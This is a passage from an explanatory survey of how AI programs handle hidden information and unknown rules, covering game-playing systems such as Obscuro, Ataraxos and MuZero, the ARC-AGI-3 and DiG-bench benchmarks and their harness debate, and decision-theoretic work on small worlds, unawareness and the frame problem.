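If tails is the lucky side instead, selling tails earns $0.50 and selling heads costs $0.50, and Player 2 should guess heads 75% of the time. The guessing stage and its payoffs are the same as before. Only the value of selling has changed, and Player 2 never guesses after a sale. Player 2's best play therefore depends on payoffs in a branch that the players did not take, so the guessing stage, unlike a chess position, can't be solved on its own.

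Brown and Sandholm show that Player 2 can go wrong by treating Player 1 like the tiger, which means estimating how Player 1 behaves, updating on it and choosing the best guess. Suppose Player 2 expects Player 1 to play three-quarters of heads coins and half of tails coins. When Player 1 plays, the coin is then heads with probability 0.6, so the best guess is always heads. This calculation is correct if Player 1 behaves as expected. But once Player 1 notices that Player 2 always guesses heads, Player 1 will sell every heads coin and play every tails coin, for an average of 75 cents.

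Researchers usually aim for a *Nash equilibrium*, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that every finite two-player zero-sum game has a definite value if the players may randomise. A player who uses an equilibrium strategy in such a game averages at least that value, whatever the opponent does. A strategy's *exploitability* is how much less it earns against its most damaging opponent than an equilibrium strategy would. In Coin Toss, always guessing heads has an exploitability of 75 cents, and guessing heads a quarter of the time has an exploitability of zero.

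### Obscuro and Fog of War chess

Fog of War chess, which hides much of the board, combines these difficulties with the ordinary tactics of chess. Players win by capturing the king, and there is no check, so a player may lose the king to a piece they never saw. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) describes Obscuro, the first program to play this game better than any human.

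An information set in Fog of War chess can be enormous. Zhang and Sandholm constructed a case in which both sides advance all their pawns until they block one another, then shuffle their other pieces behind them. One player's hidden pieces can then be arranged in about two billion ways. Information sets are much smaller in real games because both players try to find out where the other's pieces are. They averaged 17,264 positions in a sample of 1,000 games, though the number can jump from hundreds to millions and back within a few moves.

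A larger problem is that each player has to reason about what the other believes. Whether a bluff will work depends on what the opponent considers possible, which depends on what the opponent thinks Obscuro considers possible, and so on. The programs that beat people at poker dealt with this by including every situation connected by such a chain. Two-player Texas hold'em has at most about 1.6 million of these, which fit easily in memory, but Fog of War chess can have 10¹⁸. After only two moves by each player, two positions that look completely different can be linked by a chain of nine steps.

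After every move, Obscuro lists all the positions consistent with everything it has seen. The list is usually short enough to store but too long to analyse, so the program reasons carefully about only a small part of it. It starts with the part of the game tree it analysed on its previous turn and adds positions drawn at random from the list until it has a few hundred starting points. For each newly drawn position, it pessimistically assumes that the opponent knows the true state of the board.

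The program then discards part of the old tree. It keeps the positions that are consistent with what it has observed, and those that, given its observations, the opponent might still consider possible. It drops positions that matter only for deeper levels of reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks. This method isn't guaranteed to find the best move, because a dropped position could in principle affect it. Zhang and Sandholm acknowledge this but argue that the method usually works in practice.

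Obscuro uses a version of *counterfactual regret minimization* to find a strategy for the remaining game. The algorithm starts with some strategy for each player and repeatedly revises both. At every information set, it records each move's regret, which is how much better that move would have done than the current mixture of moves. It then shifts probability towards moves with high regret. In Coin Toss, if Player 2 always guessed heads, Player 1 would start playing only tails coins, and Player 2's growing regret for not guessing tails would lead Player 2 to guess tails more often. The strategies can swing back and forth, but in a two-player zero-sum game their averages approach an equilibrium. Obscuro uses the latest strategy instead of the average, but a perfect opponent could typically gain only about half a pawn from this within the part of the game Obscuro has examined.

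While one part of the program revises the strategies, another expands the tree by extending lines that at least one player has reason to enter and scoring the new positions with Stockfish. When time runs out, the tree usually has about a million nodes and reaches about 11 moves ahead, counting both sides' moves. If the program judges that randomising is safe, it chooses at random among at most three moves. Otherwise it plays the move with the highest probability.

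Obscuro bluffs. In one game, it captured with an unprotected bishop. Its opponent couldn't see where Obscuro's queen was, so taking the bishop would have risked losing their own queen. Obscuro also takes risks that look foolish in ordinary chess. If White opens with the c-pawn and Black replies with the d-pawn, White can sometimes move the queen to a4, where it attacks the black king along an open diagonal. If Black doesn't guard against this, the game ends on White's next move. Obscuro occasionally loses this way when it plays against itself. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of these losses are consistent with the best play, since a player who always guarded the diagonal would give up too much elsewhere.

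Obscuro scored 85.1% in a 1,000-game match against the previous best program, with 834 wins, 33 draws and 133 losses. It won 97 of 100 completed games against people rated from 1450 to 2006 on Chess.com, the main site for Fog of War chess. It then beat the top-ranked player, rated 2318, by 16 to 4 in a 20-game match. The player could study the first ten games overnight before playing the last ten. Twenty games is a small sample, but equal players would produce a score that lopsided only about once in 85 matches. The games were fast, at three minutes per player plus two seconds a move, which probably suits a computer, although people seldom play Fog of War chess more slowly. Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor.

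Further matches indicate that the program's strength comes from both its search and its chess knowledge. When Zhang and Sandholm let the program randomise more freely, the standard version scored 70.2% against that variant. Randomising is necessary, but too much of it gives weight to poor moves that the calculation hasn't yet ruled out. They also replaced Stockfish's evaluation with a crude formula that counts pieces and visible squares. The standard version scored 81.9% against this variant, which still scored 55.0% against the previous best program.

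Stockfish evaluates positions as though both players could see the whole board, so its evaluations aren't strictly valid in Fog of War chess. They work anyway because the game is quite similar to ordinary chess. Zhang and Sandholm expect that more complex games would need an evaluation learned for each game, and that many of them would have more possible positions than a program could list.

### Poker

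Poker was the first major test of these ideas. Two-player limit hold'em, in which the rules fix the size of each bet, has about 10¹³ decision points, and researchers essentially solved the whole game. The no-limit version has about 10¹⁶¹, so researchers usually solved a simplified game, such as one with only a few bet sizes, and used the resulting "blueprint" strategy in the real one. Brown and Sandholm's Libratus also worked out a more detailed strategy for each situation as it arose.

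In Coin Toss, a program that recalculates only the current stage can easily make the mistake of guessing heads every time. The techniques in Brown and Sandholm prevent this by accounting for what the opponent could have earned elsewhere, such as by selling the coin. Libratus used these techniques to become the first program to beat top professionals at two-player no-limit hold'em, in 2017. DeepStack, from a different group, beat professional players at about the same time, and Pluribus beat top professionals at six-player tables in 2019. With more than two players, an equilibrium strategy no longer guarantees a good result, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well comes from its matches rather than from a theorem.

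Specialised poker programs have since become commercial products. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (2026) lets researchers test their own agents against a program that handles two or more players and a range of betting formats. That program outperformed Slumbot, a past winner of the annual computer poker competition, and serves as a superhuman standard for measuring general-purpose language models.

Results for language models have changed quickly. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* (2026) found that a regret-minimising program beat every model tested at two simple forms of poker, although the larger models could win chips from opponents that weren't playing an equilibrium strategy. The strongest models it tested, GPT-4o and o4-mini, were far behind the state of the art by the time the study appeared. A few months later, *PokerSkill* (2026) reported expert-level poker from language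 models without additional training or a program to calculate equilibria.

### Stratego

Stratego has far more hidden information than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and the opponent learns a piece's identity only when it fights. A Texas hold'em player can have any of 1,326 hands, while a Stratego player's pieces have more than 10³³ possible arrangements. That is too many for a program to list, or to cover with a few hundred random samples.

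DeepMind's DeepNash avoided the difficulty by not searching. Perolat, De Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, trained it by self-play to choose moves directly. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that it reached third place among human players on Gravon, an online Stratego site.

Programs now play Stratego better than people. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes Ataraxos, which beat the four-time world champion Pim Niemeijer with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Ataraxos cost a few thousand dollars to train, whereas DeepNash was a multimillion-dollar project. Among turn-based games that programs play better than people, Stratego now has the most hidden information, far more than the previous record holder,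 Fog of War chess.

Ataraxos returns to using a belief state, but without listing every possible arrangement of the opponent's pieces. One neural network proposes moves and predicts results, as in AlphaZero. A second, trained on the first network's self-play games, learns to predict the opponent's pieces from what a player has seen. During a game, the program uses this belief network to generate plausible arrangements and tries out its candidate moves in each. It then adjusts its move probabilities by one step of the same kind it used in training, and picks a move according to them.

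Self-play used to be unreliable in games like this because two learners can keep cycling through the same strategies as each adapts to the other, as in Coin Toss. Ataraxos reduces the problem by coordinating the size of its strategy changes with the strength of a penalty that keeps the strategy from becoming too extreme. Both are large early in training and smaller later.

Niemeijer knew the program's strategy would not change during the series, and he had three weeks and a financial incentive to find a weakness in it. Another three-time world champion, Vincent de Boer, considered this a large handicap for the program. At the 2025 world championship, visitors played 40 more games against Ataraxos and won two.

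Sokota and colleagues used the same techniques for Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, and for *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third. Their programs outperformed the best earlier ones in both games. Bluffing is useless in Hanabi, so the techniques are evidently useful for more than deceiving opponents.

### StarCraft and other real-time games

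A game of StarCraft II can involve thousands of actions. DeepMind's AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, the game's top league, in 2019 after training against many earlier and specialised versions of itself. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at the team game Dota 2 the same year. It also trained against its past versions, and it relied on detailed rewards that people had designed.

*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a program that achieved superhuman play in a smaller real-time game with far fewer resources. Generals.io is a war game on a grid of up to 23 × 23 squares, where players see only their own territory and the squares next to it. A player wins by capturing the enemy's general. The program learned by playing against the current version of itself, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost, and trained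 for seven days on four graphics processors. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18, and came first in all ten weekly rankings during two months on the public site.

The program has no explicit belief state. It receives the current view, some memory of what it has seen, and a record of the enemy's total army and territory, which the game shows to everyone. Straka and colleagues examined the network for signs that it tracked the enemy general's location. Most of it was hard to interpret, but one component did appear to track the general. After the first contact with the enemy and before the general came into view, it focused on the correct 3 × 3 block of squares 32% of the time and on that block or a neighbouring one 79% of the time. Random guessing would give 1.6% and 12%. Training for wins alone seems to have produced something similar to a belief about a hidden fact, though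 it is still unclear whether the program uses this component to choose its moves.

Language models still have trouble writing programs that play StarCraft. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026) gives each model an hour to write a bot for the original StarCraft and improve it through practice games. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, produced bots that won 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written bots. The models that practised most against strong opponents generally did best. These results are only weak evidence of how well models handle hidden information, because the models also have to write and debug a large program in an hour, while the strongest opponents are established programs.

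### What the programs knew in advance

Hidden information no longer seems to be the main obstacle between chess programs and the real world, though it was once reasonable to think so. Programs now beat the best people at Stratego and Fog of War chess, which have far more hidden possibilities than anyone can list, and the cost of building these programs has fallen sharply.

But all of these programs were given the rules of their game, and their methods depend on having them. Obscuro's list of possible positions is reliable because the program can generate every legal move the opponent might have made. If the opponent could do something the rules didn't cover, the list might never include the true position, however much the program sampled. Ataraxos learned to guess hidden pieces from simulated games in which the identity of every piece was available. A company negotiating with a competitor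 may never find out what the competitor was hiding, so it can't collect training examples in the same way. Sokota and colleagues therefore recommend their approach for problems where someone can build a fast, accurate simulator.

A simulator's accuracy matters as much as its speed. Straka and colleagues wrote a version of Generals.io that runs more than 40 million turns a second on one graphics processor. To check it, they replayed 10,000 games from the public site, and their version matched the original on every square after every turn. Nobody can test a simulation of a market or a hospital to that standard.

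In the tiger problem, a single wrong number in the rules can turn an expected gain into an expected loss. Suppose the agent believes that listening is 85% accurate when the true figure is 65%. It still listens until one side has two more reports than the other, then opens the other door with 97% confidence. Its true chance of being right is about 78%, and opening the door earns −15 points on average instead of the +7 it expects. The agent has updated its beliefs correctly at every step, and listening longer under the same rule would not reveal that the 85% was wrong.

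## Unknown rules: finding out how the environment works

The agent in the tiger problem could discover that it hears less well than it believes if it treated its accuracy, an unknown rule, as another hidden fact and kept a belief about it, as it does about the tiger's location. Suppose it considers accuracies of 85% and 65%. While the tiger stays put, a pair of reports should agree 74.5% of the time at the higher accuracy and 54.5% at the lower. If only 11 of 20 pairs agree, the evidence favours 65% by about six to one.

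This works because someone listed the two candidates in advance. A person who starts an unfamiliar video game without instructions has no such list, even if the screen shows everything in the game. The player may also have to discover the goal, since it is possible to learn exactly how every piece moves and still not know what counts as winning.

### MuZero's learned model

AlphaZero could search ahead because programmers had given it the rules, which fixed the position that follows each move. MuZero, which DeepMind announced in November 2019, learned a substitute. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues describe it in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (2020). Its neural network has three parts:

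- *h* turns what the program has observed into a list of numbers, *s*⁰, which represents the current situation.
- *g* takes such a list and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next list: (*r*¹, *s*¹) = *g*(*s*⁰, *a*¹).
- *f* takes any list and gives move probabilities and an expected result, as AlphaZero's network did for real positions.

MuZero can run a tree search much like AlphaZero's inside its own predictions by applying *g* repeatedly. In training, the program feeds *g* five consecutive actions from a recorded game, then adjusts all three parts to bring the predicted rewards, results and move probabilities closer to the recorded ones. The numbers don't have to describe the board, so the network can ignore the background colour of a video game, for example, if it never affects the score.

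MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi, slightly surpassed it at Go, and set a new record on a standard collection of 57 Atari games. The game software helped by listing the legal moves in the actual position and reporting the score. MuZero also needed about 20 billion frames of practice for each Atari game, equivalent to more than ten years of continuous play at normal speed. An agent that has to cope with a new environment within hours can't learn this way.

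### Writing the rules down

Language models can learn a game from far less play, because they can write down a guess about the rules and test it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema that organises a model's work around this idea. The agent decides which patches of the screen are objects and which of their properties matter. It then writes a program that predicts the effect of each action, and checks the program against everything that has happened so far. When the program fits, the agent can use it as a simulator to plan without using up moves in the real game.

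Suppose a red square moves one cell to the right each time the agent presses a key, then stops beside a grey cell. The agent can add a line to its program that makes grey cells block movement, and that line immediately applies to every grey cell on the screen. MuZero would have to adjust its network over many such collisions. The line may be wrong, because perhaps the square can only move three times, but the agent can test this by moving the square somewhere else.

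ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* shows that GPT-6 Astra invents its own shorthand to keep track of a game. One of its notes, "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", records the turn, the player's position, what the player is carrying and which way it faces. In a separate test that let Astra run code, it played a maze game with guards by writing programs for navigation, then combat, then moving patrols. A fourth program compared predictions with what Astra saw.

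### DiG-bench

In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues (2026) tried to measure rule discovery separately from other skills. Their benchmark (short for Discovery in Games) consists of 70 handmade games. The player sees a short piece of text, usually one line, presses a key and sees how the text changes. Most games have fewer than ten actions. Each game has 1 to 16 levels, with limited steps per level and limited lives. The instructions mention these limits but not the rules or win conditions. Some games also hide part of the state.

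The rules vary widely. In one game, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Another has Knights and Knaves, the truth-tellers and liars of traditional logic puzzles, and the Knaves start telling the truth when the Knights outnumber them.

Many games have a "creative mode", a sandbox where the player can experiment without using up the level's steps. In one game, the player learns on the second level to build a bridge over a barrier. The third level has three barriers in a row, and the bridge is too short. In the sandbox, the player discovers that standing on a tilde makes the bridge three times as long. By then the level can no longer be won, so the player waits for the steps to run out, restarts the level, carries the tilde to the barriers and crosses.

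Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 won 50 games, the most of the eight models that played all 70. The weakest, Qwen 3.6 27B, won one. For every game, at least one person won on a first attempt, but this combines the best results of many people, who were mostly keen on puzzles and sometimes spent more than an hour on a game. Combined in the same way, the eight models won 57 games. On the two hardest of the benchmark's seven tiers, together they won 9 of 20, partly because the team sorted the games by how hard they were for machines. The runs ended in August 2026, before GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 4 or Claude Fable 5.2 came out.

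The most informative result comes from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, an older model, which won 18 games without being told the rules. Battleday and colleagues then had it play again with a short, plain-language description of how each game worked and what counted as winning, but no advice on strategy. This time it won 69. The model, the games and the controls were the same both times, so the comparison isolates the effect of not knowing the rules. If Gemini had been losing mainly because it planned badly or misread the text, a description of the rules would not have helped it win 51 more games. It also almost stopped using the sandbox, as one would expect if it had little left to find out.

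Most models played each game only once, so small differences between them may be luck, though luck can't plausibly explain 51 extra wins. Only Gemini received the rules, and other models would gain different amounts. Opus 5, for example, had only 20 games left to win. Gemini was told both how each game works and how to win it, so the experiment doesn't show which was harder to discover. The team also had the impression that Gemini played worse as its record of a game grew longer. Knowing the rules saves a lot of experimenting, so part of the gain may come from a shorter record.

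When Gemini did work out a game, it needed about as many steps as people. On the levels that both beat, it averaged 46 steps and people averaged 49.

### ARC-AGI-3

The best-known test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March 2026 and describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). It has 135 games, 110 of them private. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours, and can use up to five keys, an undo command and a click on any cell. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and the first level of each is easy enough to teach the basics. The model learns from the prompt only that it is playing a game and that its goal is to win. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation considered only games that at least two of them completed.

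Systems score higher for using fewer actions. If *h* is the median number of actions among people who completed a level, and the system took *a* actions, it scores (*h*/*a*)² for that level. The formula caps the ratio at 1.15, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate, and gives later levels more weight. For example, in a five-level game where the median is 10 actions on every level, a system might take 10 actions on each of the first three levels and 20 on the fourth, and never finish the fifth. Its level scores would be 100%, 100%, 100%, 25% and 0%. With weights from 1 to 5, its game score would be (1 + 2 + 3 + 4 × 0.25) / 15, or about 47%.

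Very low scores make a system seem to have achieved less than it did, since finishing a level in five times the human number of actions earns only 4%. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored only 48% on the public games.

At launch, the best model scored 0.5%. *Continual Harness* (Karten, 2026) reports that the record was still only 1.5% at the end of June. It later rose from under 8% to nearly 100% in two months. The table gives scores on 55 private games. They come from ARC Prize's *Results*, its reports on the benchmark and on Astra, and its year-end results, which were released on December 4 and reported in Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (2026). The standard harness lets a model keep only the notes it chooses to write. The "provider adapter" also preserves the model's private reasoning and summarises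 long histories.

| Model | Release or test date, 2026 | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

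(ARC Prize's list does not name the harness behind Fable 5.2's 97.7%, but the standard one gave 81.2%.)

ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. GPT-6 Astra, with the provider adapter, used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize observes that leading models generally play a game about as efficiently as a person once they understand how it works.

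A company could also raise its score by training a model on thousands of similar games. The foundation believes something like this happened, perhaps by accident, with its two earlier benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 used those benchmarks' numbering of colours in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. Nobody can train directly on the private ARC-AGI-3 games, which the foundation deliberately made different from the public ones. But companies could still train on similar games, so the speed at which scores have risen may overstate how much better models have become at learning unfamiliar things in general.

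### What the harness gap means

OpenAI was puzzled when GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, scored 7.8% on a set of puzzle games. It found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so Sol had to work out the game again each turn from its past moves and some brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest moves. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized older material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced one-sixth as much output.

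OpenAI argues that its models learn to work with their earlier reasoning in view, and that they can see it in ChatGPT and its coding agent Codex. A test that leaves this reasoning out therefore measures a different set-up from the products people use.

ARC Prize wanted a minimal harness because a score obtained with a harness built for particular games partly measures the ingenuity of whoever wrote it, and because it believed a truly general AI would not need such help. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build harnesses around three of the public games, then tried those harnesses on the others. One harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0 on another. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet responded to OpenAI's published results by rejecting harnesses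 made for the benchmark but accepting general settings that any customer can use, if ARC Prize reports the settings and the cost.

Since September, ARC Prize has reported both kinds of score. It still thinks a future general AI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same interface and leaves the model to decide what to write down.

Both scores measure a model together with its memory system. The standard harness is also a memory system, though a very restrictive one, and a model does well with it partly by taking good notes. The choice of system changes the ranking, since Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra with the standard harness but loses to it with the adapter. The adapter score better predicts what a product can do, because the product will have that memory. The standard score is more useful for comparing how well models preserve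 what they have learned when they can pass on only a page of notes.

The private reasoning seems to be only part of the explanation. With reasoning switched off, Astra scored 35.2% on the standard harness, twice its 17.5% on the "low" setting. This may be because a model with no private reasoning writes out its reasoning in its reply, which the harness keeps. But the adapter raised the score without reasoning to 96.7%, so the way the adapter handles the rest of the history probably also matters a great deal.

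Results from DiG-bench suggest that tools add little in games this small once a model can remember what it has seen and thought. The benchmark's basic harness preserved the models' reasoning, and in about 94% of runs it kept the entire history of the game. Kimi K3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did no better on the hardest games when Battleday and colleagues put them in harnesses with coding tools. Neither did Opus 5 in Prime Agent, a product that had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The evidence is thin because it comes mostly from single runs of 20 games.

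Schema shows how much a harness can improve older models' scores. Using Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, Zeng and colleagues reached 99% on the public games when the best official score was below 8%. They used the stronger model to rerun the games that went badly and kept the better result, and the public games are easier than the private ones, but neither fact could account for most of the difference.

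Researchers still dispute how much of the early difficulty came from reading the grid. Battleday and colleagues translated five ARC-AGI-3 games into text, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose official score was 0.4%, beat all five in about as many steps as people. They conclude that ARC-AGI-3 probably tests vision in part. The *ARC-AGI-3* report denies that reading the grid was holding models back, citing the harness that raised Opus 4.6's score on one game from 0 to 97.1%. However, the translated games were run in the DiG-bench harness, which, unlike the official test, also let Gemini keep its reasoning. Running the original grids and the text versions in the same harness would show how much each change contributed.

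### What the designers still fix

The player of these games doesn't know the rules, but the designers do. Each game is a small program that doesn't change while the player learns it. In ARC-AGI-3, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, so a single clear observation can settle a question. The tiger agent receives unreliable reports and needed 40 of them to get odds of six to one.

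The player also knows that every game has a win condition to find. Meeting it opens the next level, which confirms that the player has understood at least part of the goal. People have beaten every game, so a player who is stuck can be confident that a solution exists and isn't unreasonably long.

Experimenting is also easy. The games have so few keys that a player can try them all within the first minute. ARC-AGI-3 penalises wasted actions and DiG-bench limits them, but a failed experiment damages nothing outside the game. The player who ruined the third level while learning about bridges lost one life and restarted the level from the same position.

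## Open environments: when the possibilities cannot be listed

The rules of a game have been written down, even if a player doesn't know them. In an *open environment*, by contrast, nobody, including the designer, can list in advance all the states, actions and effects that matter. Building a house is an everyday example. *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 1998) mentions the economist Oliver Hart, who planned a house without foreseeing that city regulations might forbid the driveway.

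Hart's situation differs from partial observability. The agent in the tiger problem doesn't know which door hides the tiger, but both doors are on its list and each has a probability. Hart had not thought of the regulation, and so gave it no probability, not even a low one. The agent can also calculate whether listening is worth losing a point. Hart couldn't have calculated whether calling the city about the driveway was worth the trouble, because the value of the call depended on the missing possibility.

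| Environment | Does the agent know the present state? | Does the agent's list cover every possibility? | Does anyone's? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Tiger problem | No | Yes | Yes |
| ARC-AGI-3 game | Mostly | No | Yes, the designer's |
| Building a house | No | No | No |

### Small worlds and large worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the theory of rational choice its standard form in a 1954 book. In it, a person lists the possible states of the world, gives each a probability and chooses the act with the best expected result. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972), a later edition of the book, connects this ideal with the proverb "Look before you leap". Taken to its extreme, the proverb would require people to consider every possible plan for the rest of their lives and choose one now. Savage called that "utterly ridiculous" and added that nobody could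 plan a picnic or play chess that way either.

In practice, people choose a *small world*, a simplified problem in which they can plan ahead, and deal with other decisions when they arise. Savage could not give general rules for choosing a small world, and suspected that the choice depended on judgement and experience.

In one of Savage's examples, Jones has to choose between a sedan, a convertible and keeping $1,000. The simple analysis treats these as three certain outcomes. But the convertible is worth more if Jones gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and the money is worth more if someone in the family falls ill. So the outcomes that are certain in the simplified "small world" are gambles in the large one. Chess doesn't have this problem because a win counts as 1 whatever happens afterwards.

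Savage still imagined a complete large world. Each state of a small world groups together several large-world states, without leaving any out. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, considers what happens when nobody has the complete list. On Binmore's reading, Savage's theory requires only that a person's judgements be consistent. The person achieves this by imagining each discovery they might make, asking what they would then believe, and revising their first guesses until all their judgements are consistent. To do this, they must be able to say what the discoveries might be. Nobody would blame Isaac Newton for failing to consider that a photon might be in two places at once. After a surprise like that, Binmore argues, it can be reasonable to think again from the start instead of just updating the old probabilities.

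Binmore does not object to using the theory in games, since a game is almost by definition a small world. *Savage Revisited* (Shafer, 1986) had already suggested that calculating expected utility is a way of arguing by analogy, in which people compare their own problem with that of a gambler in a pure game of chance. The analogy is good for some problems, but another argument is better for others.

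### Why standard models leave no room for unawareness

Economists call Hart's condition *unawareness*. It matters to them because people can't write contracts about things they haven't thought of. Dekel and colleagues asked whether the usual way of modelling knowledge could represent unawareness.

The usual model has a list of states, and an event is a set of them. "There is an intruder", for instance, is the set of all states with an intruder. For each state, the model specifies which events a person knows have happened and which events the person is unaware of. Dekel and colleagues set three requirements:

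1. A person who is unaware of an event doesn't know that it has happened, and doesn't know that they don't know.
2. Nobody knows that they are unaware of a particular event.
3. A person who is unaware of an event is also unaware of being unaware of it.

People may still know that they have overlooked something without knowing what. The standard model adds the seemingly harmless assumption that a person knows anything that is true in every state.

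Together, these rule out unawareness. Suppose Hart is unaware of the regulation. By the third requirement, Hart is also unaware of being unaware of it. The first requirement then implies that Hart doesn't know this fact: "Hart does not know that Hart is unaware of the regulation." But by the second requirement, that fact is true in every state, so under the standard assumption Hart must know it. This contradiction means that Hart can't be unaware of the regulation.

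Weaker assumptions don't help much. If people merely know whatever follows from what they know, then anyone who is unaware of one thing knows nothing. The same is true if people merely recognise obvious truths, such as "if it rains, it rains", about the things they are aware of.

A story about Sherlock Holmes shows a flaw in the model. A dog barks at human intruders, and a cat howls at intruding dogs. One night both are silent, and Holmes concludes that nobody came. Watson misses the significance of the silence and still thinks that a human, a dog or nobody might have come. Watson seems unaware of something, and in the model this happens only in the state with no intruder, so "Watson is unaware" and "there was no intruder" are the same set of states. Since Watson has thought of the possibility that nobody came, the model implies that he is aware of being unaware.

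Dekel and colleagues attribute these problems to two assumptions. The first, which causes Watson's problem, is that a fact is fully described by the set of states in which it is true. The second is that every state includes an answer to every question. Hart's own picture of the future should instead have consisted of states that don't specify whether the regulation is in force. Economists have since built models with several lists of states, in which some lists use a richer vocabulary than others.

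*Standard State Space Models of Unawareness (Extended Abstract)* (2016) argues that Dekel and colleagues did not establish their general claim. It distinguishes three notions of awareness and finds that standard models may be inadequate for one but can represent the other two. Either way, a POMDP's belief state covers only the states on its list, so it can represent a possibility the agent thinks very unlikely but not one the agent has never considered.

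### Frames, boats and elephants

AI researchers ran into the same difficulty when they tried to write down what a program needs to know. McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, held that a program needs a general representation of the world to act intelligently in it, and they wanted the program to choose a plan by proving that it would work. To prove that one person could telephone another, they had to add the assumption that people who have a telephone still have it after looking up a number. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a program might need 100,000 statements about what doesn't change. The need for so many statements is called the *frame problem*. It hardly arises in chess, where a program updates the few squares a move affects and leaves the others alone.

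Logicians later found compact ways to state that things stay the same unless an action changes them. *The Frame Problem in Artificial Intelligence and Philosophy* therefore distinguishes this technical problem from the philosophical problem of how an agent can tell what is relevant to its decision without checking everything it knows.

The *qualification problem*, which McCarthy identified in 1977, is that nobody can list everything that could stop an action from working. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a boat that holds two people. Anyone solving it assumes that the boat has oars and doesn't leak, but countless other things could be wrong with the boat. McCarthy proposed that a program should assume by default that the only obstacles are those that follow from what it has been told and from common knowledge, though it may have to withdraw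 this conclusion later. The rules of chess, by contrast, state every condition for castling.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made a similar criticism of *micro-worlds*, small artificial domains such as the simulated table of coloured blocks that Terry Winograd's program SHRDLU could discuss and rearrange. Many researchers hoped to extend and combine such domains until they covered ordinary life. Dreyfus argued in the late 1970s that this would fail, because everyday situations make sense only against a background of purposes, skills and customs that is not a list of facts. Language models have since acquired much of this background from text, without anyone writing it down as rules. Dreyfus seems to have been right that joining micro-worlds together would not cover ordinary life, but too pessimistic about what computers could learn in other ways.

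In "Elephants Don't Play Chess" (1990), the roboticist Rodney Brooks proposed that robots should sense the world often and react to it, instead of planning with a detailed internal description. He argued that the world is its own best model because it is always up to date and contains every detail.

Brooks also criticised earlier AI for leaving perception out. Tellex and Watkins (2026), in *Elephants Still Don't Play Chess*, point out that chess programs received the position as symbols. ChatGPT can now read most boards from a picture, but in December 2025 it struggled with a vintage Star Wars set and asked which figure was which piece. The same set had confused Tellex and a young nephew. They picked up Chewbacca and found the symbol for a knight underneath, although looking under the pieces is not part of the rules of chess.

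Herbert Simon thought critics drew too sharp a line between chess and the world. In "The Structure of Ill Structured Problems" (1973), he argued that chess itself is ill structured for a player with limited time and memory. The rules define the whole game, but no player can use them to search to the end. Players instead set themselves smaller problems, such as winning a pawn or protecting the king, and revise them as the game goes on. An architect similarly breaks a vague request for a house into smaller problems that are clear enough to solve. For Simon, how well structured a problem is depends partly on who is solving it.

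Simon was right about how people play chess, and Savage's remark about the game makes much the same point. But chess still differs from building a house, whoever is playing. Everything a chess player needs to know follows from the position and the rules, so a player with enough computation could find the best move. Hart could not have deduced the city's regulations by thinking about the plans, even with unlimited time.

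### Agents inside the world they act on

A chess player is outside the board, so no legal move can change the player's memory, copy the player or end the player's existence. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) compares someone playing a video game, who sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, with an agent that is part of its environment. This *embedded* agent has no fixed boundary where its inputs and outputs cross, and it is smaller than the world it has to understand. It can also think about and change itself, and it is made of the same material as everything else.

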